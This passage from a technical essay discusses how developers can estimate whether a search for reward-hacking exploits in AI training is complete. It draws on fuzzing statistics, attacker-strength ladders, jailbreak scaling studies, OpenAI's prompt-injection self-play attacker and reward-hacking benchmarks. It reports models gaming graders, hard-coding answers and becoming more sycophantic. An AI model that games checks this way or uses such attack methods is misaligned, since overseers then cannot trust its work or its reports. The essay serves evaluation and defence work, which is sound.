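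The estimate agrees with the compute curve, which gains three types per doubling and therefore rises by 0.43 types per 100 runs at run 1,000. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because if the developer averages the curve over every order of the runs, its last step is exactly f1/n.

### A floor on the number of unseen types

The second estimate, Chao1 (after the statistician Anne Chao), puts the number of unseen types at f1²/(2·f2) or more. In the example that is 16/4, so the estimate is at least 4 unseen types and 22 in all.

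Suppose first that all the rare types are equally likely to turn up, and that 1,000 runs hit each one λ times on average. The numbers of types with zero, one and two hits are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. This means λ = 2·f2/f1, and the number of unseen types is f1/λ = f1²/(2·f2). In the developer's log, λ is 1, so there should be about as many unseen types as types that turned up once.

In practice, some exploit types are easier to find than others. The types found once or twice tend to be easier to find than the ones the search missed, so a λ calculated from them is too high for the missed types. Dividing by it underestimates the number of missed types, which is why Chao1 is a lower bound.

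The true number of exploit types can be far above the Chao1 estimate of 22. If the developer found three new types in each of the next two doublings, its total would be 24 by run 4,000. If the compute curve stayed straight indefinitely, f1 and f2 would stay near 4 and 2, and Chao1 would always add about four types, whether 4 or 40 were left. There could also be 4,000 unseen exploits that each have a one-in-a-million chance of being found in a given run. Together they would produce about four single finds in 1,000 runs, the same number as in the log.

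The bound also holds only on average, and a small sample can make it too high. The usual approximate 95% interval for the example runs from 19 to 47 types.

### Counting program behaviours like species

Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to fuzzing, which is automated testing with generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an animal caught in the survey, and each distinct program behaviour, such as a path through the code, corresponds to a species.

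He ran a popular fuzzer called AFL for a week on a library that reads JPEG images. The 12-hour and 24-hour totals in the last column are calculated here from his counts.

| Time | Inputs generated | Paths found | Estimated total paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 64 million | 4,944 | 6,400 |
| 24 hours | 125 million | about 5,100 | 5,200 |
| 1 week | 973 million | 5,392 | 5,408 |

After 24 hours, AFL had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach, and Böhme suggests that a tester should probably stop there. AFL then found about 300 more paths and went well past the estimated total. The 12-hour estimate was about 1,000 paths too high, even though Chao1 is supposed to be a lower bound. The counts were still more useful than the time since the last find. At 12 hours, AFL had gone 18 minutes without a new path, although the Good–Turing estimate of the expected wait was about a minute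 and a half. At 24 hours, AFL had found a new path 31 seconds earlier, but the expected wait was 15 minutes. A developer who stops an exploit search because it has found nothing new for a long time is relying on the same unreliable signal.

Böhme also used Good–Turing to bound the chance of a crash when no input has caused one. A first crash would have to be a new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than a new behaviour of any kind. The textbook chapter *When To Stop Fuzzing*, in The Fuzzing Book, teaches this method for estimating residual risk, the chance that further testing would still find a bug.

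The counts can also forecast a longer search. If u is the estimated number of unseen types and S(n) the number found so far, one formula from ecology gives the expected total after m more runs:

S(n + m) = S(n) + u·[1 − (1 − f1/(n·u + f1))^m]

With Chao1's u = 4, this forecast and the straight compute curve are close at first and then separate:

| Total runs | Types if the compute curve stays straight | Types forecast from Chao1 |
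|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21 | 20.5 |
| 4,000 | 24 | 21.8 |
| 25,088 (one training step of Xiaomi's size) | 32 | 22.0 |

Both forecasts fit the log. The second levels off at 22 only because the formula treats a lower bound as the total. Ecologists usually don't forecast beyond twice the original sample, and Böhme cites a proof that no method can reliably go beyond about ln(n) times the sample. For 1,000 runs, that limit is about 7,000 runs, well short of a single training step.

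### The cost of each further find

If most remaining bugs are rare, each new one should take much more computation to find than the last. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured this on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated extra machines by rescaling the clock, so that a bug found after six hours on one machine counted as found after 45 minutes on eight. This is optimistic because it ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines.

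The number of additional vulnerabilities rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines, as in the developer's compute curve. In one illustration, a company that multiplies its machines by 100 finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with 100 times as many machines as the company now has should then find at most five more. Finding the same bugs again is much easier. With 512 machines, the fuzzer needed less than a minute to match what one machine had found in almost six hours.

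Three of the six programs that Böhme and Falk tested with AFL gained new test inputs even more slowly than the straight line predicted. On one of the six, an XML parser, code coverage unexpectedly began to rise faster. They kept fuzzing it for three months and found two straight phases, so a forecast from the first would have been too low.

For the developer, this suggests that a large training run would quickly find any of the 18 known exploits left in the suite and any others more slowly. But this compares the model to a fuzzer whose methods stay the same, while finding one exploit may lead a model in training to related ones.

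### When the search learns as it goes

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a use of Good–Turing or Chao1 on a language-model exploiter. The nearest uses are on text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies Good–Turing to arbitrary facts in training data. *Forking* uses it to predict how often text will continue in a way that the training data did not contain. Its estimates closely tracked how this rate varied with the frequency of the preceding words, but they were too low overall. Applying either method to an exploiter would require only a count of how many runs found each type of exploit, which Xiaomi, for example, did not publish.

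Both estimates assume that the odds of finding a given exploit are the same on every run. Many fuzzers are designed to change those odds as they run. When an input reaches new code, for example, AFL saves it and generates variations on it, which makes nearby code easier to reach. The resulting error in the estimates is called adaptive bias. Böhme expected it to fade as discoveries slowed, and his first tests, on six programs with ten 100-hour campaigns each, were encouraging.

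*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates of residual risk were systematically and substantially too low for fuzzers that learn from feedback, because the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. A tester who stopped when the estimated risk looked acceptable might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the true risk down to that level.

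The proposed corrections are also inaccurate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested three of them on eight programs. One underestimated the chance of a new discovery by an average factor of more than 2,000. Another, which averages separate estimates for each saved input, overestimated it by a factor of about 70. Their own improvement reduced that to about 30. A developer with 1,000 test runs shouldn't expect a more accurate estimate than specialists can get with millions.

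An exploiter is adaptive if it reads notes from earlier runs or if the developer fine-tunes it on its own successes. The developer can let it learn for as long as that helps, then freeze its weights, prompt and notes. After that, the developer can run a final batch of independent runs and count repeats only in that batch. The estimates then apply to the frozen exploiter.

Telling the exploiter to avoid known exploits is a sensible way to find new ones, but it makes the counts meaningless. If the exploiter obeyed perfectly, all 18 types would appear exactly once. Good–Turing would then give a 1.8% chance of a new type per run, and the Chao1 variant for when f2 is zero, f1(f1 − 1)/2, would give 153 unseen types.

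Runs that share a prompt can also make the search look more thorough than it was. Suppose the 1,000 runs consisted of 50 runs on each of 20 prompts. A type that turned up 30 times under one prompt and never under the others looks thoroughly explored, but that prompt may just have contained a useful hint. Counting prompts instead of runs corrects for this. If six types appeared under only one prompt each, f1/n becomes 6/20, so the expected number of new types from a 21st prompt of the same kind is 0.3. A developer who wants to know what new tasks would add can count tasks in the same way.

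### What counts as one find

A single run may also find several exploits. If one long run in the example found all four types seen only once, f1/n would still give the expected number of new types per run, 0.004. But the chance that a run finds any new type would be nearer 0.1%, because such finds come in clusters.

This problem is extreme in fuzzing, because one input can reach a whole unexplored region of a program. In an example from Lee and Böhme, the hundredth input does this and raises f1 from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate jumps to 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one type not seen in any other run, which here is 3 out of 100. For fuzzers that didn't learn from feedback, this cut the median error to about a fifth of its previous value.

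The improved estimate of the chance of new behaviour was still a poor guide to actual bugs. On four programs with known bugs, it was on average about 40 to 350 times the real chance of finding a bug, because most new behaviour is harmless. A developer could bound the chance of a new exploit by counting every new strategy an exploiter tried, honest or not, but the bound would probably be similarly loose.

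The rule for merging duplicates affects the estimates even more than it affects the count of types. The developer might decide that two of the exploits that turned up once need only one repair, or that two finds of one type need separate repairs:

| Decision | Types found | f1 | f2 | Chance of a new type per run | Chao1 floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original merging | 18 | 4 | 2 | 0.4% | 22 |
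| Merge two types that turned up once | 17 | 2 | 3 | 0.2% | 17.7 |
| Split one type that turned up twice | 19 | 6 | 1 | 0.6% | 37 |

One borderline decision in either direction moves the floor from about 18 types to 37. Developers should therefore recalculate the estimates under every merging decision a reasonable reviewer might have made, and report the full range. Decisions about types that turned up once or twice need the most care, because the others barely affect the result.

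### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no exploits, no type has turned up exactly once, so f1/n is zero, which is too optimistic. The rule of three gives a usable upper limit. If each of n independent runs has probability p of finding an exploit, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. If p were higher, the search would have found at least one exploit more than 95% of the time.

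After 1,000 empty runs, the upper limit is 0.3% per run. If the model in training had the same odds, that would still allow up to 3,000 occurrences in a million training attempts, or about 75 in a training step the size of Xiaomi's. The limit applies to all unfound exploits together, so these occurrences could come from one exploit or from hundreds of rarer ones. To lower the limit to three occurrences in a million attempts, a developer needs a million empty runs.

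The rule also assumes that auditors notice every exploit. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 0.6%. As with Good–Turing, runs that share a prompt don't count as fully independent. If none of 20 prompts produced an exploit, the developer could conclude only that at most about 14% of similar prompts would.

Repeating a search until one round finds nothing, as Xiaomi did, weakens the result further. At a true rate of 0.3%, a round of 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of finding nothing. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one empty round is about 40%, even if the repairs in between never reduce the rate. The developer can avoid this by running a fresh batch after the first empty round, with its size fixed in advance, and applying the rule to that batch alone.

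### Exploits outside the exploiter's reach

All these estimates cover only exploits that the exploiter has some chance of finding. Böhme says his hold only within a fuzzer's search space, and compares its limits to those of a net that can't catch animals smaller than its mesh. The asymptote he estimates is what the same fuzzer would find with unlimited time. Analysts can sometimes work out from the source code which parts of a program a fuzzer might reach, but *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that no method can do this for every program.

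Repeat counts contain no information about exploits that the exploiter cannot reach. All the cheating patterns in Xiaomi's repair tasks needed the internet, so an exploiter without network access would never have found any of them, however many runs it made. Its f1 and f2 would have been the same whether or not those exploits existed.

Limits on a model's ability have the same effect. The Pythia models failed every programming problem 10,000 times, so the rule of three puts their success rate on each below about 0.03%. That bound was probably right for Pythia, but no one could have predicted from Pythia's results that Gemma-2B would solve some of the same problems.

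## Whether a larger or better-trained attacker finds more

One exploiter may find exploits that another can't. Most developers have access to several models of different strengths, including older ones, so they can check whether stronger attackers find more. If the strongest finds no more than the others, that is some evidence of saturation, though weaker than it looks.

### The ladder test

A ladder test runs attackers of increasing strength against the same target, with the same scaffold and budget. The attackers can be models of different sizes, models with different training, or successive checkpoints from one training run. The developer runs all but the strongest attacker, uses the results to predict how many exploit types the strongest will find, and then runs it to check. A correct prediction gives some reason to extend the trend to a model that doesn't exist yet. If the prediction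 is badly wrong, the developer shouldn't use the trend to extrapolate further.

The developer with the coding suite gives two weaker models 1,000 runs each, and they find 8 and 13 exploit types. The main exploiter found 18, as a straight line through those two results would predict. The number of types found does not level off across these three attackers, and extending the line predicts that a fourth attacker, one step stronger, would find 23.

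This is a weak check, because the developer already knew the main exploiter's result. Any three rising results can also be made to fit a straight line if the developer is free to choose how far apart to place the attackers on the strength axis. The developer therefore needs to choose a measure of strength in advance, such as training compute or a benchmark score.

Steps on the ladder can also be converted into runs. On the compute curve, the main exploiter reached 8 types after about 100 runs and 13 after about 315, so each step was equivalent to about 3.2 times as many runs. If a stronger attacker only searches faster, the middle attacker should reach 18 types after about 3,200 runs. If it stays at 14 instead, the other four types probably require an ability it doesn't have, and the main exploiter may be missing further types for the same reason.

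The attackers must also be equally willing to cheat, because a model that refuses looks just like one that can't find anything. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) removed most refusals before comparing 22 attackers by fine-tuning each on about 1,500 harmful examples. It also used the same independent judge for every attacker's results. If a developer let each exploiter report its own finds, the comparison would measure how well the exploiters judge as well as how well they search.

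The shared budget needs to be large. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a small budget could hide most of the difference between the attackers.

### Exploits that appear above a threshold

If every attacker on the ladder finds the same number of exploits, the plateau can also be false, because all of them may be too weak to find the exploits that remain.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, showed that an exploit can appear abruptly. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse at what the designer wanted. In four of those five, performance dropped suddenly at a particular size, a change they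 call a phase transition.

In one traffic task, an agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Average speed went up because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but average commute time also went up because the stopped car never arrived. Testing only the smaller networks would have found no exploit.

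Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends isn't enough to ensure safety. They also tried to detect sharp changes in behavior by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but each detector performed close to chance on at least one of five tests. Four of the nine flawed rewards caused no harm at any agent size they tried. Their agents were small networks trained from scratch on a single task, so language models may not have such sharp thresholds.

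A threshold can also appear when an attacker's ability improves gradually. Suppose five attackers are ranked by strength, and the chance of finding a difficult exploit in one run rises tenfold with each step, from one in a million for the weakest to one in 100 for the strongest. Their chances of finding it in 1,000 runs are then about 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 63% and almost 100%. A developer with only the first three attackers would most likely miss the exploit, though the fifth would almost certainly find it. Recording partial progress, such as when an attacker locates the answer file but fails to open it, may give earlier warning.

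### Success as a function of the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues later found a smoother pattern in attacks on language models. They tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. Each attacker tried to jailbreak a target into answering 50 harmful requests, using four published methods and up to 25 attempts per request. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Averaged over the targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score.

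For a single target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores. They define the gap on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = 1.73 · gap − 0.79

The last line is their median fit across targets, an S-shaped curve with a success rate of about 31% when attacker and target have equal scores. The table, calculated here from that formula, covers four attackers and a target that scores 90%.

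| Attacker's score | Gap | Predicted success rate | Expected successes on 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | −4.0 | 0.04% | 0.02 |
| 31% | −3.0 | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| 62% | −1.7 | 2.3% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0 | 31% | 16 |

The strongest attacker actually run scored about 62%. A tester would probably see no successes from the first two attackers and perhaps one from the third, which would make the target look very hard to break. The fourth would succeed on about 16 requests. An S-shaped curve is flat at both ends, so flatness alone doesn't show whether the attackers have found almost everything or almost nothing.

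Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a curve to targets from one family of open models, Qwen2.5. They used it to predict attack success against closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, all of which outscored every attacker. The predictions closely matched the results. The approach failed on four early Llama models, which were much harder to break than expected from their scores, probably because of unusually heavy safety training.

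A smooth curve doesn't rule out thresholds for individual exploits. An average over 50 requests can rise steadily even if each request goes from impossible to easy at a different capability level. Likewise, the totals of 8, 13 and 18 could come from exploit types that each appear abruptly. The developer could then forecast roughly how many types a stronger attacker would find, but not which ones or how serious they would be.

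The result also depends on the measure of capability. Attack success correlated more strongly with the social science parts of the exam than with the scientific and technical parts, perhaps because jailbreaking involves persuasion. For attacks on a coding suite, a measure of programming ability is probably better. A general exam score also doesn't measure what specialised training can add. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may fail if someone trains a weak model into a much stronger attacker.

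### How far fine-tuning can bring a threshold forward

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied tasks on which small models do no better than chance but larger ones succeed. Fine-tuning on such a task made the ability appear in weaker models than before. They repeated this with different amounts of training data and fitted a formula that predicts when the ability will emerge.

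They tested the method on four standard language benchmarks where larger models had already shown the jump. Using only small models, they could in some cases accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. A developer whose next model will use ten times as much compute as its exploiter would be well beyond the range they tested.

Snell and colleagues knew which task to train on, but a developer hunting for exploits may not. The developer can fine-tune an exploiter on leaked answer files and learn whether a slightly larger model would use them. But there are no examples of a kind of exploit that nobody has seen, so the developer can only train the general skill of searching and hope that it carries over.

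### GPT-Red

OpenAI trained that general skill on a much larger scale in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. A successful injection makes the agent do what the attacker wants instead of what its user asked for.

The training used self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defenders learn at the same time. In each round, the attacker received a goal and one place where it could edit what the defender would read. It could test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The training procedure rejected attacks that broke the rules, rewarded the attacker if a valid attack worked, and rewarded the defender for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had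 to find new attacks.

OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against past models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented.

GPT-Red was compared with people on scenarios from a 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. The models wrote new attacks to replace the ones people had written for the competition. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the defender, it did about as well as the people on average. It did considerably better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did best.

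OpenAI warns that this result doesn't make GPT-Red better than human red-teamers in general, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it never explored. This limitation matters when trying to bound what remains unfound, because the competition supplied the scenarios and goals, while someone searching a grader for exploits has to work out where to look. The human attacks also came from an earlier event, so the two sides weren't compared on the same budget.

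A separate experiment compared independent attempts with sequential ones, in which the attacker could learn from each of the defender's replies. Both methods used the same number of queries. Both improved with more queries, but sequential search succeeded more often, especially when the number of queries was larger. The attacker was a prompted model with frozen weights, not GPT-Red, so the advantage of sequential search came from the scaffold and not from attack training.

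In the most relevant test for a ladder, GPT-Red and an unmodified GPT-5.5 attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, using ten data-theft tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training. Both attackers used the same scaffold, which let them choose the order of the tasks and carry lessons from one to the next. Each made three separate attempts at the whole set. They made similar progress on the easier tasks for the same number of tokens, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

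GPT-5.5's plateau, like the Pythia models' flat curve, therefore came from the attacker, not the target. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, so its extra finds came from training and didn't require a larger model. A developer whose exploiter has levelled off should try training it before concluding that the search is finished.

This is still a small test by the company that built the attacker. GPT-Red had also practised data theft in training, though not in these scenarios, so the result is weaker evidence about entirely unfamiliar kinds of attack. If GPT-Red eventually levels off too, its plateau could have the same cause.

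### Training that narrows the search

Training can also make an attacker worse at finding the full range of attacks. In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by training against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks found against one didn't always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had adapted to each. An attacker trained against defenders that didn't learn was better at beating those defenders but worse against new ones.

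A developer who fine-tunes an exploiter on one coding suite could run into the same problem. The exploiter might find the same few exploits hundreds of times and rarely try anything else, so the Good–Turing estimate would be close to zero and the search would look saturated. Training on many different graders should help. The developer can also compare the number of exploit types found before and after fine-tuning. A higher success rate with fewer types suggests that the search has narrowed.

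Developers can also compare checkpoints from the training run to see whether more training produces a stronger attacker. OpenAI tested successive versions of an attacker against successive versions of the defender, and later attackers did better against nearly every version. Some of the more complex kinds of attack appeared only late in training, so a developer who stopped early would have missed them, even if the early checkpoints had seemed to level off.

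An exploiter also becomes a poor test once the target has trained on its attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios then fell below 4%. On attacks and scenarios that OpenAI kept out of this training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the time, with a highest rate of 89%. The held-out attacks were deliberately strong and some failures came from grading errors, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough that a developer should use a different attacker to test a target trained this way.

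### Ability and willingness

Training affects both a model's ability to cheat and how readily it does so. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models realistic multi-step tasks that had shortcuts, such as copying answers from a metadata file. The instructions didn't mention cheating. DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The two models share an architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning.

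Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and exploit use, not as proof of cause, because all of the later training differed. The benchmark also measures willingness to use exploits, not the ability to find them on request. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest task success rate, 88.5%, and used no exploits on the standard tasks. Ranking it last as an attacker for that reason would be a mistake, because it might well find more exploits than R1-Zero if instructed to cheat.

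A model that never exploits on one set of tasks can also start when the tasks get harder. On harder versions of the same tasks, with the same shortcuts available, exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2% and R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. The rise for Opus 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself, but the pattern across models is clear. Honest solutions to the harder versions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, so shortcuts saved more work. A developer who runs a ladder only on the easiest tasks in a suite could underestimate how often a model will cheat on the rest.

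Developers can also train willingness directly. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use reinforcement learning to train a "hacker" against a frozen reward model, a grader trained to predict human preferences. The hacker's reward is the reward model's score, minus a penalty if a second network, the auditor, classifies its answer as an exploit. The auditor keeps learning from the hacker's answers, so old exploits gradually stop being rewarded. Another penalty keeps the hacker's language close to the original model's, which prevents gibberish but may also rule out some unusual exploits.

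Beigi and colleagues report that an attacker trained only to cheat on coding tests also became more sycophantic. The rate at which it gave up correct answers when a user disagreed rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, and the rise accelerated once cheating on the coding tests had levelled off. A plateau on one kind of exploit may therefore reveal little about what the same attacker is learning elsewhere. Their auditor uses the reward model's internal activations, so the method doesn't carry over directly to a suite graded by ordinary unit tests.

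### How quickly a known exploit spreads

A ladder compares how many exploits each attacker finds, but an exploit's effect on training also depends on how quickly it spreads. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this in 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each problem had one of two known loopholes. In some, a model could write its own tests and pass those, and in others it could hard-code the answers to visible examples. The paper defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts used the loophole.

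Some models that rarely used a loophole before training soon used it most of the time, while others that started with a higher rate took longer. How soon this happened depended on the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task, and it varied between repeated runs with the same settings. The four exploit types that appeared only once in the developer's 1,000 runs could therefore become dominant during training sooner than some of the common ones.

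SimHack forecasts onset without running the training in question. For each task, it stores the probabilities that an attempt is correct, uses the loophole, or does neither. It then simulates a batch of attempts and updates the probabilities. In simplified form, the update is:

new probabilities ∝ α(batch) × old probabilities + β(batch)

Here α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds the influence of what happened on other tasks in the batch. SimHack learns both from completed training runs. Many simulations then give a range of likely onset times.

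Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model and used it to predict onset for the 4B model under eight training set-ups. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Predictions from five real runs of each set-up were worse, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Both methods had zero error in one set-up, probably because cheating never reached the threshold within the training period. Without that set-up, SimHack's average error is about 12.9%.

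SimHack successfully predicted from a smaller model to a larger one, but it relied on conditions that an exploit search wouldn't have. It used the same pool of tasks for both models and needed a sample of the 4B model's attempts before training. Like the extreme-value forecasts, it covers only exploits that someone has already defined. Once the next model is available to sample from, the developer could use a similar method to estimate how quickly each of its 18 known exploit types would spread.

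## Whether better scaffolding finds more

The ladder test keeps the scaffold fixed and changes the model. A developer can also keep the model and improve the scaffold, for instance by giving the exploiter a debugger, notes from earlier runs or a second model that reviews its plans. If weeks of such work produce no new exploit types, that is some evidence of saturation. This evidence is harder to interpret than a compute curve because hours of engineering vary much more than tokens do.

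### Keeping a log of the work

For each change to the scaffold, including those that gained nothing, the developer should record how many hours it took and how many exploit types the exploiter found before and after, at the same budget. Suppose a developer tries ten changes over 120 hours, and three of them, which took 24 hours, raise the count from 12 types to 18. Counting only the successful changes gives 4 hours per new type, but counting all ten gives 20. If the first 30 hours produced four of the six new types and the other 90 hours produced two, the later returns were about one type per doubling of effort. A string of failures is stronger evidence that the exploiter is near the upper bound if the changes were different in kind, because ten rewordings of one prompt are closer to one attempt than to ten.

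The developer should build the scaffold on one set of targets and measure it on another. Otherwise the scaffold may end up containing hints about particular exploits, and its gains won't carry over to new tasks. The developer with the coding suite could build the scaffold on an older suite and count the exploit types it finds on the current one. After that, the developer can tune the scaffold freely on the current suite, since it also wants to find those exploits.

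Differences in scaffolding effort can distort comparisons between models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) notes that in one study METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did lighter work on the rest.

### METR's 2024 guidelines

In 2024, METR published an early elicitation procedure meant to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without evaluators doing all of it. The evaluators practise on a development set of tasks, then measure the model on a test set. They begin with basic elicitation, which means some fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and a scaffold that at least lets the model reason in writing, run commands and manage tasks too long for its context window.

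The evaluators then read the failed runs and sort the failures:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusals and bugs that cut off the instructions. Evaluators fix all of these, even on the test set.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators try to reduce them on the development set, but leave any that remain on the test set.
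- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that could cause trouble on others. An agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators can treat these as spurious, or work on them during development and accept what is left.

Evaluators may stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and either every major cause of failure or the top five. The limit of five keeps the work manageable, but evaluators can reach it while new kinds of failure are still appearing, so stopping there is poor evidence of saturation.

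Refusing to cheat would be a spurious failure in an exploit search, as would submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left. METR lets evaluators count a run with a spurious failure as a success. That makes sense for estimating ability, but a developer can't repair an exploit that no run has produced, so it should fix the cause of the failure and run the exploiter again.

Sorting the failures takes judgement. Evaluators who can't think of a fix will call a failure real, even if another team would have fixed it in a day. METR therefore asks them to declare that they don't expect another team to do much better, and ideally another team then tries. METR also treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning of overfitting. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the categories behave as described, and it called its recommendations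 "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### What METR does now

METR now uses two general scaffolds for most of its measurements. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe first generates strategic advice, then generates several possible actions and carries out the one its raters score highest. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares them with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. It uses a time horizon like AISI's, but at a 50% success rate instead of 80%.

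With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resampled versions of the data, and with GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code barely changed its preliminary result, so more tokens probably wouldn't have produced a large advantage.

A good way to test a plateau is to try a scaffold that someone else has put far more effort into. Here that produced no large gain, but a moderate one is still possible because METR's wrappers for the two products were rough and the products are mostly meant for people who check on the agent as it works. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes finished by offering more help when there was no user. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so a scaffold chosen for one model may not suit the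 next.

The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent change in what AI can do in practice came from products like Claude Code and Codex, and that METR misses this change by testing models in its own harness. METR has tested both products several times without seeing major improvements. But METR's tasks involve no human input, so the essay could still be right about interactive work.

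Outside evaluators also depend on what developers tell them. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used its own test results, the model's reasoning traces and OpenAI's assertions about elicitation. A log of each change to the elicitation, the hours spent on it and the resulting gain would make such assertions easier to check.

### Gains by type of improvement

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five ways to improve a hacking agent on a small compute budget. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model, and had no help from people or stronger models. The main tasks, 54 for development and 36 for testing, came from a competition for high school students.

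| Improvement | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Makes up to 10 fresh attempts per task | Significant gains with diminishing returns |
| Longer attempts | Raises the limit from 10 to 30 rounds of interaction | Significant gains with diminishing returns; the agent often repeated one command |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model revise the task prompt after each failure | Largest gain within the budget |
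| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on 33 of its own successful runs | Better on new tasks, but longer training reduced variety |
| Workflow search | Has the model redesign its own scaffold | Better single attempts, but noisy progress |

Eight hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, costing under $36, raised the attacker's success rate by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 0.58. Part of this gain comes from retrying, because the baseline is the success rate of a single attempt and the attacker could make several. Comparing prompt refinement with repeated attempts is fairer. Refinement solved more tasks in the same number of attempts, and it needs only one extra model call per attempt.

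A flat curve for repeated attempts therefore doesn't show that an exploiter has reached its limit, because a scaffold change that takes very little effort might find more. Wei and colleagues recommend that, at a minimum, evaluators increase the number and length of attempts until the results saturate, and report evidence of the saturation. Their results suggest that evaluators should also try prompt refinement.

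Self-training and workflow search take more work because the attacker has to collect development tasks and test each new version. They are more useful when the attacker gets only one try, for example against a login page that locks after several failures. An exploiter can reset a coding task any number of times, so it makes sense to start with the methods that take less work. The ranking comes from one older model and 36 test tasks, and might change with a larger budget.

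### AISLE's test of small models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showcased vulnerabilities that the model had found in widely used software. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested whether small, cheap models could find them too. Its author, Stanislav Fort, founded AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing such flaws. He gave eight models the vulnerable function from FreeBSD, an operating system, and told them where its input came from. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. A flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder. One model recovered the full chain of reasoning and another recovered part of it.

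Fort concludes that the advantage in AI security comes from the system around the model rather than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

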